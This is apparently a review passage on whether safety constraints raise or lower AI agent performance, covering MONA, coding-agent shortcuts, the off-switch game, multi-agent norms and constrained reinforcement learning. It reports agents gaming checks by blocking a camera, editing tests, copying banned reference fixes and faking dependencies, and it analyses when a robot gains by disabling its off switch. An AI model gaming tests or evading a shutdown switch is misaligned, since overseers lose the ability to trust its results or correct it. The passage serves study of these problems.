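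In a second experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent's decisions depended on nationality, and it scored higher than is possible without that information. The MONA agent's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as an agent can without it. People only wanted the agent to follow the rule about leaving out nationality, so the experiment shows better compliance and no other improvement.

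The third test used a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original project's public data, that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, the agent cheated in 0 percent and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent.

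That success relied on nearly ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already behaved as intended. When Heath replaced it with approval from a trained classifier, the best agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat or to do the task properly.

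Farquhar and colleagues name several other limits. MONA cannot prevent a single-step hack, such as writing the expected answers into the code. Hacking also returned when they based approval on the outcome of a simulated continuation. And an overseer may reject a brilliant plan because it looks wrong, as the program AlphaGo's 37th move did in its second game against Lee Sedol. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems.

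### Coding agents that look up the answer

Coding agents often train on bugs that developers have already fixed, so an agent may find the published fix and copy it. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that before its developers added defenses, agents read the project's history in 4.6 to 20.5 percent of cases, edited test files in 2.4 to 19.4 percent, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9 percent.

A written ban does not reliably stop this. *AuraForge* (2026) tested 26 combinations of agent and model on security tasks and told the agents not to retrieve the reference solution. The agents retrieved it anyway in 16 percent of 5,174 runs, and one model did so in up to 40 percent of its runs. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) found that agents setting up software sometimes created a fake replacement for a missing component so that the checks would pass. Telling them not to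 made this less common but did not end it.

Enforced limits work better when they cover every route to the answer. The AuraForge team first hid only the commits (saved changes) that contained the solution, but agents exploited the rest of the history, so the team deleted all of it. LEGO-RL hides the history while the agent works, blocks the agent's network access, and undoes any changes to the tests before grading. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also protects its coding environments against leaked solutions and adds training examples intended to discourage hacking.

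The best evidence that less hacking can mean more real success comes from the Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*. They trained one version of a coding model normally and another with a penalty for shortcuts detected by monitoring. These are averages over three sets of coding tasks:

| Outcome | Normal training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
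| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The measured score fell by 7.7 points, but passes that used a shortcut fell by 28.0 points, so passes without one rose by 20.3. Someone who looked only at the test results would have concluded that the penalty made the model worse.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the same monitoring was used to identify clean passes, so any shortcut it missed counts as a real success. With shortcuts counted as failures, the normally trained model also got sharply worse late in training. Stopping its training earlier would have narrowed the gap, although the Qwen Team found that the penalized model did better throughout.

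Blocking shortcuts to the answer cannot fix tests that check too little. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden tests that combine the same features in realistic ways. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap between the two scores grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

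Newer models may need such limits less. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that, across five sets of tasks, hacking generally became more common with each generation of models until it fell sharply with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. The rates depend on how many opportunities to cheat each task offers, so they don't directly measure a model's tendency to cheat.

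### Letting a person veto an action

Another general safeguard is to let a person stop the agent. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when this is worthwhile. In their model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to a person, $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide.

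A person who knows $U$ allows the action when it is positive and stops it when it is negative, so deferring is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ on average. Without the person, the robot can get only the better of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and 0. The advantage of deferring is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0) \;\ge\; 0.$$

Suppose the action is worth $+10$ or $-8$ with equal probability. Acting at once is worth $\tfrac12(10) - \tfrac12(8) = 1$. Deferring is worth $\tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(0) = 5$, because the person stops the harmful action. The gain comes from the person's knowledge, and a robot that already had it would earn 5 without deferring.

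People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$ in either case, deferring is worth

$$\tfrac12(1-e)(10) - \tfrac12 e\,(8) = 5 - 9e.$$

Deferring is worth 4.1 if the person errs 10 percent of the time and 2.75 if they err 25 percent of the time. At an error rate of $4/9$, or about 44 percent, it is worth 1, the same as acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

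The person has to be much more reliable if the robot is usually right. If the action is worth $+10$ with probability 95 percent and $-8$ otherwise, acting is worth 9.1 on average, and deferring to a person who errs with probability $e$ is worth $9.5 - 9.9e$. The veto lowers the average result if the person errs more than about 4 percent of the time, because it then blocks more good than harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

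The robot also needs to doubt its own estimate. If it is certain that a flawed proxy is correct, it expects to learn nothing from a veto, so it has a reason to disable the switch unless it believes the person never errs. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot defers too often to be of much use.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot can have a reason to disable its off switch even when the person overseeing it is perfectly rational, if each of them sees only part of the situation. For example, the person might reasonably stop a safe action because they cannot see the evidence that it is safe. A robot that has seen the evidence would do better by going ahead.

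## Can limits on every agent raise the reward of the group?

In the off-switch game, the person responds to the robot, but both want the same outcome. When agents have different interests, limiting all of them can leave each one better off, even if each would do worse as the only one limited. This has happened in simulated groups of learning agents. Teams of language-model agents have also completed more of their tasks under shared rules, though mostly because the rules included instructions for coordinating. Limiting a single agent helps it only if the others respond in its favor, and they may take advantage of it instead.

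### A ban on one player or on both

The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In this table, A's points come first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore defects either way. B faces the same payoffs and also defects, so each gets 1. If a rule bans defection for both, each gets 3. If it bans defection only for A, B still defects and A gets 0.

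A's own ban lowers A's score from 1 to 0, and B's ban then raises it from 0 to 3. As with the catch limit on every fishing boat, the subset argument does not apply to this gain, because the rule also changes what the other player does.

A penalty for defecting can have the same effect as a ban. Defecting earns 2 extra points against a cooperator and 1 extra against a defector, so any penalty above 2 makes cooperation the better choice in both cases. Agents then cooperate, and none of them is penalized. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* describes social norms this way, as soft constraints that agents usually follow because it is in their interest.

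### Limits that others can see

Sometimes a limit on one agent does help that agent. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up options, known as *commitment*, because the other side then has to adjust.

Suppose an agent is buying a machine part that is worth $140 to its company, and the seller would accept anything above $60. Without a limit, they settle halfway, at $100. If the company caps the agent's spending at $80 to prevent expensive mistakes, and the seller knows this, the seller can only sell for $80 or less, which saves the company at least $20. If the seller doesn't know about the cap, they may hold out for $100 and lose the sale. And if the seller needs at least $90, the cap prevents the company from buying the part.

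Commitment can also solve the prisoner's dilemma if the limit makes one player's move depend on the other's. Suppose B moves first and knows that A can only copy B's move. B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B cooperates and both get 3. Without the limit, A would defect even if B cooperated. B would expect this and defect, and both would get 1. Limiting only A therefore triples A's score, even though both players choose perfectly.

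An agent can get some of this benefit by punishing those who break agreements. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make agreements they are free to break. When most players were punishers, the punishers clearly outperformed the players who broke agreements.

### Norms that agents learn from punishment

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studies simulated agents that develop their own rules, instead of having them set in advance as in the previous examples. In one game, agents eat berries of three colors and can replant bushes in any color. A color grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group gets the most berries if everyone plants the same one. But half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half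 from green ones, and planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. In a similar second game, there are two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if the agents mostly clean up the same kind.

The agents can zap each other. An agent zapped once freezes for 25 steps, and if it is zapped again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points. Each norm-learning agent trains a classifier on every zap in the group to predict whether the group would punish what another agent is doing. The agent gets a bonus for zaps that match the prediction and a larger penalty for zaps that don't. Accidental patterns in early punishment can therefore become a norm.

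Groups of norm-learning agents earned a higher total reward on average than groups of ordinary learners, which could also zap. Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times. They subtracted the reward lost to punishment from the total and left out the bonuses. The norm-learning agents did not zap less often, so the gain must have come from zapping different agents.

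Some of the gain may also come from information, since the classifier learns from punishments across the whole map. Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves gained less but still beat the ordinary learners. The norms were not always good, and some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

### A harmless taboo

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) fixed the norms and studied how agents learn to enforce and obey them. Groups of eight agents collect berries worth 4 points each. One color is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats a berry of that color, further berries are worth only 1 point. The delay makes it hard to learn which berry caused the loss.

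The researchers compared three versions of the game:

- **No rules.** Punishing another agent costs the punisher 20 points and the target 35.
- **One taboo.** An agent that eats a poisonous berry changes color in the eyes of the others. Anyone who punishes it earns 15 points, and it still loses 35.
- **Two taboos.** The same happens to agents that eat one kind of harmless berry.

The agents never learned to avoid the poison without rules, but they did with one taboo. The group's total reward also ended up higher, even though each justified punishment lowered that total by a net 20 points.

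The second taboo raised the total further in the middle of training. The researchers divided training into ten periods and compared 15 groups in each condition. Groups with two taboos did significantly better in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the result for the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons. This seems to be because two forbidden berries produce more offenders early on, so agents get more practice at chasing and punishing them and learn to do so sooner, and the others then learn sooner to avoid the poison. When the researchers put single agents in a room with an offender, those trained with two taboos punished it more quickly.

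This gain differs from the one in the prisoner's dilemma because berries are plentiful and an agent that eats poison harms only itself. The taboo helps by adding an immediate penalty to a delayed harm, which was possible because the researchers knew which berry was poisonous. An agent living alone would probably benefit just as much from an automatic penalty for eating it. The value of the harmless taboo does depend on the group, since the agents have to learn to punish each other.

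### A safety lead in a team of coding agents

Language-model agents already know many human norms, as the text-game agents did, but they can neglect those norms when they work in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked teams of Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One agent managed the project and eight others each wrote a part. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching the required 27 cases would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

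The teams usually favored cost more than a single agent did. Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies on this task and on a news recommender that should avoid misinformation. These are the average changes in the safety score, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team. For sepsis, the score is the share of cases caught, and for news, it is the share of the top 50 articles that are not misinformation:

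| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Making every coder personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Agents in ordinary teams often worked only on their own part and never tested the whole program. In the sepsis task, whether anyone tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 76 percent of the lead's benefit. This is only a statistical association, and it was much weaker in the news task.

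This is hard to call an improvement in task performance, because the two goals conflict by design. The business score falls by one point out of 100 for each test patient the program treats. Catching another 31.8 percent of the 28 sepsis cases means treating about nine more patients, which lowers the score by about nine points unless the program also treats fewer healthy people. The remedies mainly changed how the teams traded one goal against the other. The lead also gained powers, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of limits.

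### Shared rules for agents with different users

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each work for a different person but share a resource, which is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. They tested several rules and roles against the same teams without them, and they scored the task itself. Three of their settings were:

- **A clinic** with a full calendar, where success means booking an urgent patient in time and finding a new slot for the patient who had to move.
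- **A group order or booking**, where success means honoring one person's request, such as ordering only a side dish.
- **A software release**, where the agents share too little testing time to finish every code change before the deadline. The score is the value of the finished changes as a percentage of the best possible plan.

The table shows each score without and with the addition, in percent. The release figures are for the hardest of three scenarios:

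| Setting | Addition | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Three booking instructions | 70.5 → 95.3 | 65.3 → 91.8 |
| Group order | House rules | 44 → 58 | 37 → 61 |
| Group order, failed runs repeated | No checkout with unread messages | 45.5 → 73.1 | 30.3 → 62.3 |
| Group order, failed runs repeated | Only a lead may check out | 45.5 → 47.4 | 30.3 → 29.4 |
| Release | Team lead without guidance | 65 → 38 | 55 → 44 |
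| Release | Agents told the priority order | 65 → 97 | 55 → 67 |

Shared rules therefore raised task scores, sometimes by a lot. One safety rule in the clinic told agents not to offer urgent patients anything but a same-day visit. That rule also describes what the score measures, so the clinic result is less surprising than it looks.

The house rules for group orders told agents not to change another person's items without permission and not to check out until everyone had ordered, but agents constantly broke them. Even with the rules, more than 90 percent of the harmful edits to other people's items came before any message from that person's agent. The enforced check on unread messages also restricts agents, and it outperformed repeating the failed runs by about 30 points. It probably worked by giving agents information. Agents that had seen the request before checking out honored it in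 56 to 68 percent of runs, compared with 19 to 36 percent for those that hadn't. Letting only a lead check out restricted the other agents more but didn't ensure that the lead had read the request.

The release teams also needed to know which changes mattered most, and a lead with no guidance made things worse. The priority order results come from only five runs per scenario.

In a fourth setting, agents shared a budget for computing jobs, and adding a lead raised the score by 13 to 57 points. The score rose both when only the lead could change jobs and when the lead only gave advice, so the gain did not require taking control away from the other agents. The leads were also told to spend the budget where it would do the most good, which may explain much of the gain.

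A rule against interference might lower the group's score in this setting. Teams of GPT and Qwen models canceled or shrank each other's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. But Paliskara and colleagues did not test a ban, so the interference may not have caused the higher scores.

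### When others can count on an agent's caution

A limit on only one agent can let others exploit that agent. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyzes crosswalks as a game of *chicken*, in which each side wants to go first but a collision is the worst outcome for both. Pedestrians usually hesitate because a human driver might be distracted or drunk. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing at once and loses 10,000 by being hit. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 10,000. If pedestrians know that an automated car always stops, they can step out every time.

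In Millard-Ball's model, this slows automated cars in cities and may make people less willing to use them. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagined the centers of Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050. He based this prediction on game theory, not measurements of real traffic. Pedestrians benefit from the same change that slows the cars, and he thinks it could encourage neighborhoods designed for walking.

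Putting the same limit on every car would not help, because pedestrians could still step out in front of the cars. A car also can't copy the conditional player in the prisoner's dilemma, because nobody wants it to threaten to hit people. A traffic light avoids the problem by giving both cars and pedestrians a rule to follow.

Caution can also hurt a group when nobody exploits it. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), language-model agents that all received the same warning kept avoiding the emptier road. Of the 240 human participants, 129 had an average travel time below 60 minutes, but none of the agents did, probably because they were too similar and all reacted to the warning in the same way. Groups that mixed people and agents had lower total costs than all-agent groups, but when agents were the majority, they had higher costs than the people.

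## When do constraints lower performance?

A safety constraint lowers an agent's return if the best way to do the task is unsafe. Agents can also lose return when a good, safe way exists. Punishment early in training can make them explore too little to find it, a filter's corrections can keep them from learning which actions are better, and a limit can be much tighter than safety requires. Better methods can recover much of the return lost in these ways, but not reward that an agent can earn only by breaking the limit.

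### When the best route is off limits

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot travels to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. It counts every step in which the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area or touching a fragile vase. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained some agents on 18 of these tasks with no limit on unsafe steps, and others with a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

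They used two learning algorithms, PPO and the similar TRPO, each with and without a penalty that adjusts itself to the budget. They also tested CPO (constrained policy optimization), which tries to stay within the budget at every update. All figures are relative to unconstrained PPO:

| Agent | Return, all tasks | Return, few hazards | Return, many hazards | Cost above budget, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
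| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with penalty | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| TRPO with penalty | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The penalties nearly eliminated the excess cost, but the agents lost at least two thirds of their return. CPO lost much less return, mainly because it often exceeded the budget.

Pruning error doesn't explain all of this loss. The simplest of Ray and colleagues' three robots, Point, can only turn and drive. When trained with penalties, it kept 35 percent of the unpenalized PPO return under PPO and 57 percent under TRPO. The four-legged robot, Doggo, kept 0 percent under PPO and 5 percent under TRPO, although it learned to walk well without a budget. Both robots faced the same kinds of hazards, so Doggo probably failed because it couldn't learn to walk and avoid hazards at the same time,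 not because no safe route existed. Ray and colleagues ran each experiment only three times and tuned the settings by hand.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this benchmark and included tasks where safety and reward conflict directly. In its velocity tasks, robots earn more reward by moving faster but must obey a speed limit. PPO with a penalty had 98 percent less cost than plain PPO and 45 percent less return. Most of the lost return is probably pruning error, because different methods scored similarly. On the humanoid robot, for example, all eight constrained methods kept 64 to 73 percent of PPO's return.

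Results on the navigation tasks are very different. PPO with a penalty kept an average of 81 percent of the return when robots drove in circles, but only 6 percent when they pressed buttons. When a car had to push a box, the methods that stayed within the limit scored from 0.03 to 1.38 times the PPO return. They all had the same limit, so the low scores must be due largely to learning error.

The score of 1.38 is for TRPO with a safety penalty, measured against a PPO baseline, so it doesn't show that the penalty improved performance. Plain TRPO might have scored higher still, since it beat PPO by 44 percent on the Point tasks in Ray and colleagues' experiments. The gain disappears when the learning algorithm is the same. PPO with a penalty scored below plain PPO on all 26 of the single-robot tasks that Ji and colleagues list.

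### Punished too early

Suppose reaching a goal is worth 10 points, falling into water on the way costs 50, and staying put is worth nothing. A beginner that falls in on 40 percent of its attempts averages

$$0.6(10) - 0.4(50) = -14$$

points per attempt, so it learns to stay put. With practice, it might fall in only 2 percent of the time and average 8.8 points. But an agent that has stopped trying never gets that practice.

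In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025), an agent in a grid world had to cross an island without stepping into the water. After early failures, it moved back and forth between two or three squares near its starting point until time ran out. It had come to expect a low return from every action, whether or not there was water nearby. A second agent, which also received its distance from the nearest water as input, learned to reach the goal.

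Most tasks don't supply such a measurement, so Mani and colleagues trained a network to estimate it from the agent's own experience. The network predicts how many steps remain before something unsafe happens, and the agent receives this prediction as part of its observation. These are the results for CPO without and with the prediction:

| Task | Performance | Unsafe events |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to goals | 6.25 → 11.63 (return) | 1.61 → 1.49 per 100 steps |
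| Press buttons | 0.91 → 2.21 (return) | 1.64 → 1.53 per 100 steps |
| Turn a pen in a robot hand | 4,154 → 7,176 (return) | 6,667 → 4,797 drops in training |
| Drive in traffic | 9% → 47% (success) | 2,715 → 1,997 total cost in training |

Three other constrained algorithms were tested on the same tasks. Across all 16 combinations, performance rose in 15 and unsafe events fell in every one. The pattern is consistent, although each combination was run only five times and the results varied a lot between runs.

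The prediction helped by giving agents information, without loosening their limits. But it didn't remove the trade-off, because when Mani and colleagues made safety a higher priority, task performance fell for every agent, including those with the prediction. They compared constrained agents only with each other, so it's unclear how much return the improved agents still lost to the constraints.

A penalty that starts too high can also make an agent too cautious. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) tested a rival to its own method, CPO, with a starting penalty weight of 1,000. The agents stayed within their limits, but their return could fall substantially.

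CPO has a related weakness when the limit allows no violations at all. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) demonstrates it with a two-step problem. The problem is like that of a robot that can enter a laboratory, where it either picks up a sample for a reward or knocks over a flask. The best policy is to always enter and pick up the sample. But the robot might start out entering half the time and sometimes knocking over the flask. While it is over its limit, CPO ignores the reward and makes whatever small change reduces breakages most. Entering more often would increase breakages, so the robot never enters more than half the time, and it earns at most half the best reward.

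Wagner and colleagues solve this by requiring each update to achieve only a set fraction of the largest possible reduction in cost. The robot can use the rest of the update to get better at handling samples, after which entering is no longer dangerous. They prove that, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, an idealized version of the method eventually reaches zero cost and the best return available at that cost. The method allows violations during training, so they recommend it for simulators and other controlled settings.

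Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead loosen the limit early in training and then tighten it. When an update steers the agent away from unsafe states, the update earns extra safety budget, which the agent can spend on exploring. The size of this credit is proportional to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ falls from nearly 1 to 0 during training. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the factor is 9, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ it is about 0.11, so the same improvement in safety earns 81 times as much credit early on.

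In one test, a simulated drone had to fly in a circle without leaving a safe area. Its return and cost were at first close to those of an unconstrained agent, and its cost then fell gradually to the limit. Xu and colleagues also gave a four-legged robot a limit close to the cost that an unconstrained agent incurs. Their agent eventually did about as well as the unconstrained one, but some other constrained methods did much worse. The limit ruled out almost nothing, so these methods lost return because of how they enforced it. The drawback of Xu and colleagues' method is extra violations early on, which would be hard to accept on a real drone.

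### When corrections hide useful differences

A filter can prevent accidents and still leave an agent with too little to learn from. Suppose a pump works best at a setting of 4, its reward at setting $u$ is $-(u-4)^2$, and a filter lowers any setting above 5 to 5. If the agent proposes 7, 8 or 9, the pump runs at 5 and the reward is $-1$ each time, so the agent cannot tell that it should propose a lower setting. Without the filter, the rewards would be $-9$, $-16$ and $-25$, which would show the agent that lower settings are better.

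Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2026). When an action has several parts, such as the thrust of two rotors, the filter hides only how far a proposal went past the limit, so the agent can still learn from moving along the limit.

How much this lowers performance depends on how the learning algorithm treats the filter. Most methods treat it as part of the environment, as the drone study did. The agent then learns an approximate value for each proposed action, and errors in the approximation may leave a small gradient for it to follow. Other methods treat the filter as part of the policy and calculate how a change in the proposed action would change the corrected one. In the blocked direction, that change is exactly zero, so the agent gets no guidance there.

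Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches using TD3, which learns a single best action for each state. Treating the filter as part of the policy gave clearly worse returns on three of four tasks. For balancing a quadrotor, for example, the return was $-66.3$ instead of $-49.4$. It did slightly better on the fourth task, balancing a pendulum. They prove that the two approaches are identical with A2C, which learns probabilities for actions.

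The usual remedy is the penalty on corrections from the drone study, which can also make an agent less dependent on its filter. In the pump example, a penalty of half the squared correction changes the rewards for proposing 7, 8 and 9 to $-3$, $-5.5$ and $-9$, so the agent learns to come down to 5. From there, the pump's ordinary reward leads it to 4. These are average returns with the filter treated as part of the environment:

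| Task | Algorithm | No penalty | Best of four penalty weights | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | A2C | −177.1 | −24.6 | −156.4 |
| Balance a pendulum | TD3 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −45.5 |
| Balance a quadrotor | A2C | −66.1 | −50.3 | −51.5 |
| Balance a quadrotor | TD3 | −49.4 | −42.8 | −42.8 |
| Reach a goal past obstacles | A2C | −19.5 | −22.0 | −56.1 |
| Reach a goal past obstacles | TD3 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −48.1 |

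The penalty greatly improved A2C's performance on the pendulum task, but only at the right weight. With the heaviest penalty, most of the gain disappeared, and TD3 did better on this task with no penalty.

In the obstacle task, every penalty lowered A2C's return. The shortest safe path runs right beside the obstacles, so the best actions are at the edge of what the filter allows, and pushing the agent away from that edge slows it down. But caution can't fully explain the lower returns, because the heaviest penalty also raised the average number of corrections per episode from 57 to 100.

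Pushing proposals back only as far as the limit helps in tasks like this. Markgraf and colleagues did this with a different penalty, which acts directly on the policy and falls to zero at the limit. When the filter was part of the policy, this penalty raised TD3's return in the obstacle task from $-51.3$ to $-26.1$, better than any TD3 result in the table. Training took about three and a half times as long as with the filter in the environment.

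### When every path looks unsafe

A planner can be so cautious that it rejects every path open to a robot. Trautman and Krause (2010) describe this as the *freezing robot* problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once a crowd is dense enough, an ordinary planner finds that every way forward risks a collision, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. People walk through the same crowds without trouble, so a usable path normally exists.

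Suppose three people are walking side by side toward a robot in a corridor six meters wide. Each person is 0.6 meters wide, and the planner adds a margin on both sides of each person to allow for errors in predicting where they will be. With a margin of 0.3 meters, the three people block 3.6 meters and the robot can get past. Predictions become less certain further into the future, so the margin grows. At 0.7 meters, the three people block the whole corridor.

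People get through tight crowds because they make room for one another. Trautman and Krause argue that predicting each person's path more accurately misses this main problem, since there may be no gap even if the robot knows exactly where everyone would walk without it. They therefore built a model in which the robot's path and the pedestrians' paths depend on each other, so the planner can count on people moving aside slightly. On recordings of real pedestrians, the planner's paths were about as good as the ones people had taken, or better.

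Assuming that people will step aside makes the robot's safe region larger, but the robot is safe only if that assumption is correct. In the crosswalk problem, pedestrians take advantage of a car that always gives way. A robot that relies too heavily on people stepping aside would do the reverse and take advantage of them.

A filter can also block actions that would make a robot safer. ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", is a safety layer that adjusts a robot's actions near a limit. It lets the robot move freely along the limit but reduces movement at right angles to it. The original version reduced movement away from the limit as well as toward it, so a robot arm near the edge of its workspace had trouble moving back toward the middle.

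Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, corrected this with a version called ATACOM-DC. Let $k(s)$ be a number that is negative when the robot is safe and reaches zero at the limit. The new version works in four steps:

1. It cancels any drift that would carry the robot toward the limit by itself.
2. The policy proposes an action $u$.
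3. A model of the robot predicts how fast $u$ would change $k$, using
$$\dot{k} = J(s)\,G(s)\,u,$$
where $G$ describes how actions move the robot and $J$ how movement changes $k$.
4. If $\dot{k}$ is positive, the robot would be approaching the limit, so the layer reduces that part of the action. If $\dot{k}$ is negative, it ignores the limit.

When there are several limits, the layer considers only those the robot would be approaching. If the model and limits are exact, this is as safe as the original, because the only actions the layer no longer interferes with are those that lead away from danger.

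Magliano and colleagues tested both versions on simulated air hockey and on a quadrotor following a target around an obstacle, with 15 runs each. Agents with the directional version learned faster on every task and generally performed better at the end. Violations stayed close to zero with both versions, although the directional one allowed slightly more at the start of training. The directional version also kept working well with wider safety margins. When agents had to learn the limits from data, it helped in one variant of air hockey and had no clear effect in another.

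The same study compared ATACOM-DC with an unconstrained agent, and the results differed by task. On the quadrotor task and one simplified version of air hockey, the unconstrained agent did somewhat better by breaking the limits. In another simplified version, the unconstrained agent's final policy was safe anyway, so the limits could reduce performance only slightly. In the hardest version, with a full robot arm, the unconstrained agent never learned the game, while the constrained agents could use the information in the limits.

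### Conditions for a loss

A limit is likely to cause a lasting loss in performance when it restricts something that keeps increasing reward, such as speed. To check for this, an engineer can train an agent without the limit in a simulator. If its violations disappear as it improves, the best policy is probably safe, and any loss under the limit comes from how the training enforces it. If the violations continue, they don't necessarily mean that the limit would cause a lasting loss, because an agent with no reason to avoid a vase may keep hitting it even if going around would barely reduce its return. The engineer could then add a small penalty for violations and measure how much return the agent gives up to avoid them.

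Even if a good safe policy exists, a loss is likely under any of these conditions:

- Beginners break the limit often, and the punishment is large compared with the reward for success.
- The filter corrects most of the agent's proposals, and the best action is well inside the limit.
- The safe region depends on worst-case predictions in a crowded or poorly understood place.
- The limit allows no violations and even the safest policy barely meets it, so the agent needs far more samples than its training budget provides.
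- A guardrail ends the run after a blocked action, although the agent could have finished the task another way.

Sometimes a constraint only slows training. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2023), a robot hand had to move an object to a new place without crossing a boundary. The constrained algorithm, CPO, needed more training than unconstrained TRPO. After training, both completed the task at least 95 percent of the time, and CPO crossed the boundary less often.

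## Do these cases show that safety and capability go together?

Each experiment so far concerns a particular agent on a particular task. It is tempting to draw a broader conclusion, that making AI systems safer also makes them more capable. This *complementarity claim* comes in at least four versions:

1. Some safety constraints improve performance.
2. Most safety constraints improve performance.
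3. Safety constraints still improve the performance of the most capable systems.
4. Safety pays so well that developers need no outside pressure to be safe.

The experiments support the claim that some safety constraints improve task performance, and a person can accept that claim while rejecting the others. In studies of whole models, safety training has raised general ability in some cases and lowered it in others. The idea that developers need no outside pressure conflicts with what one leading developer says about its own costs.

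### Who defends each version

Few researchers would deny that some constraints help, but Oh and colleagues make the broader claim that the trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent". Their theorem supports this for an agent that has to be safe anyway and has a perfect filter. They raise a similar concern about language models that reason worse after safety training. The theorem doesn't cover those models, because safety training changes the model itself instead of correcting its actions.

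Published studies can't show that *most* safety constraints help, because they aren't a representative sample of constraints. Researchers who invent a safety method are more likely to publish it if it works, while people who build benchmarks often look for tasks where safety and reward conflict.

Some writers go to the opposite extreme. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the *safety tax* as the phenomenon that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". That definition settles the question in advance. *SAVeR²* (2026) leaves it open by comparing a model's reasoning score before safety training, $J_r(\theta_0)$, with its score afterwards, $J_r(\theta)$:

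$$\text{safety tax} = \max\{0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\}.$$

A model that reasons as well as before, or better, has paid no tax.

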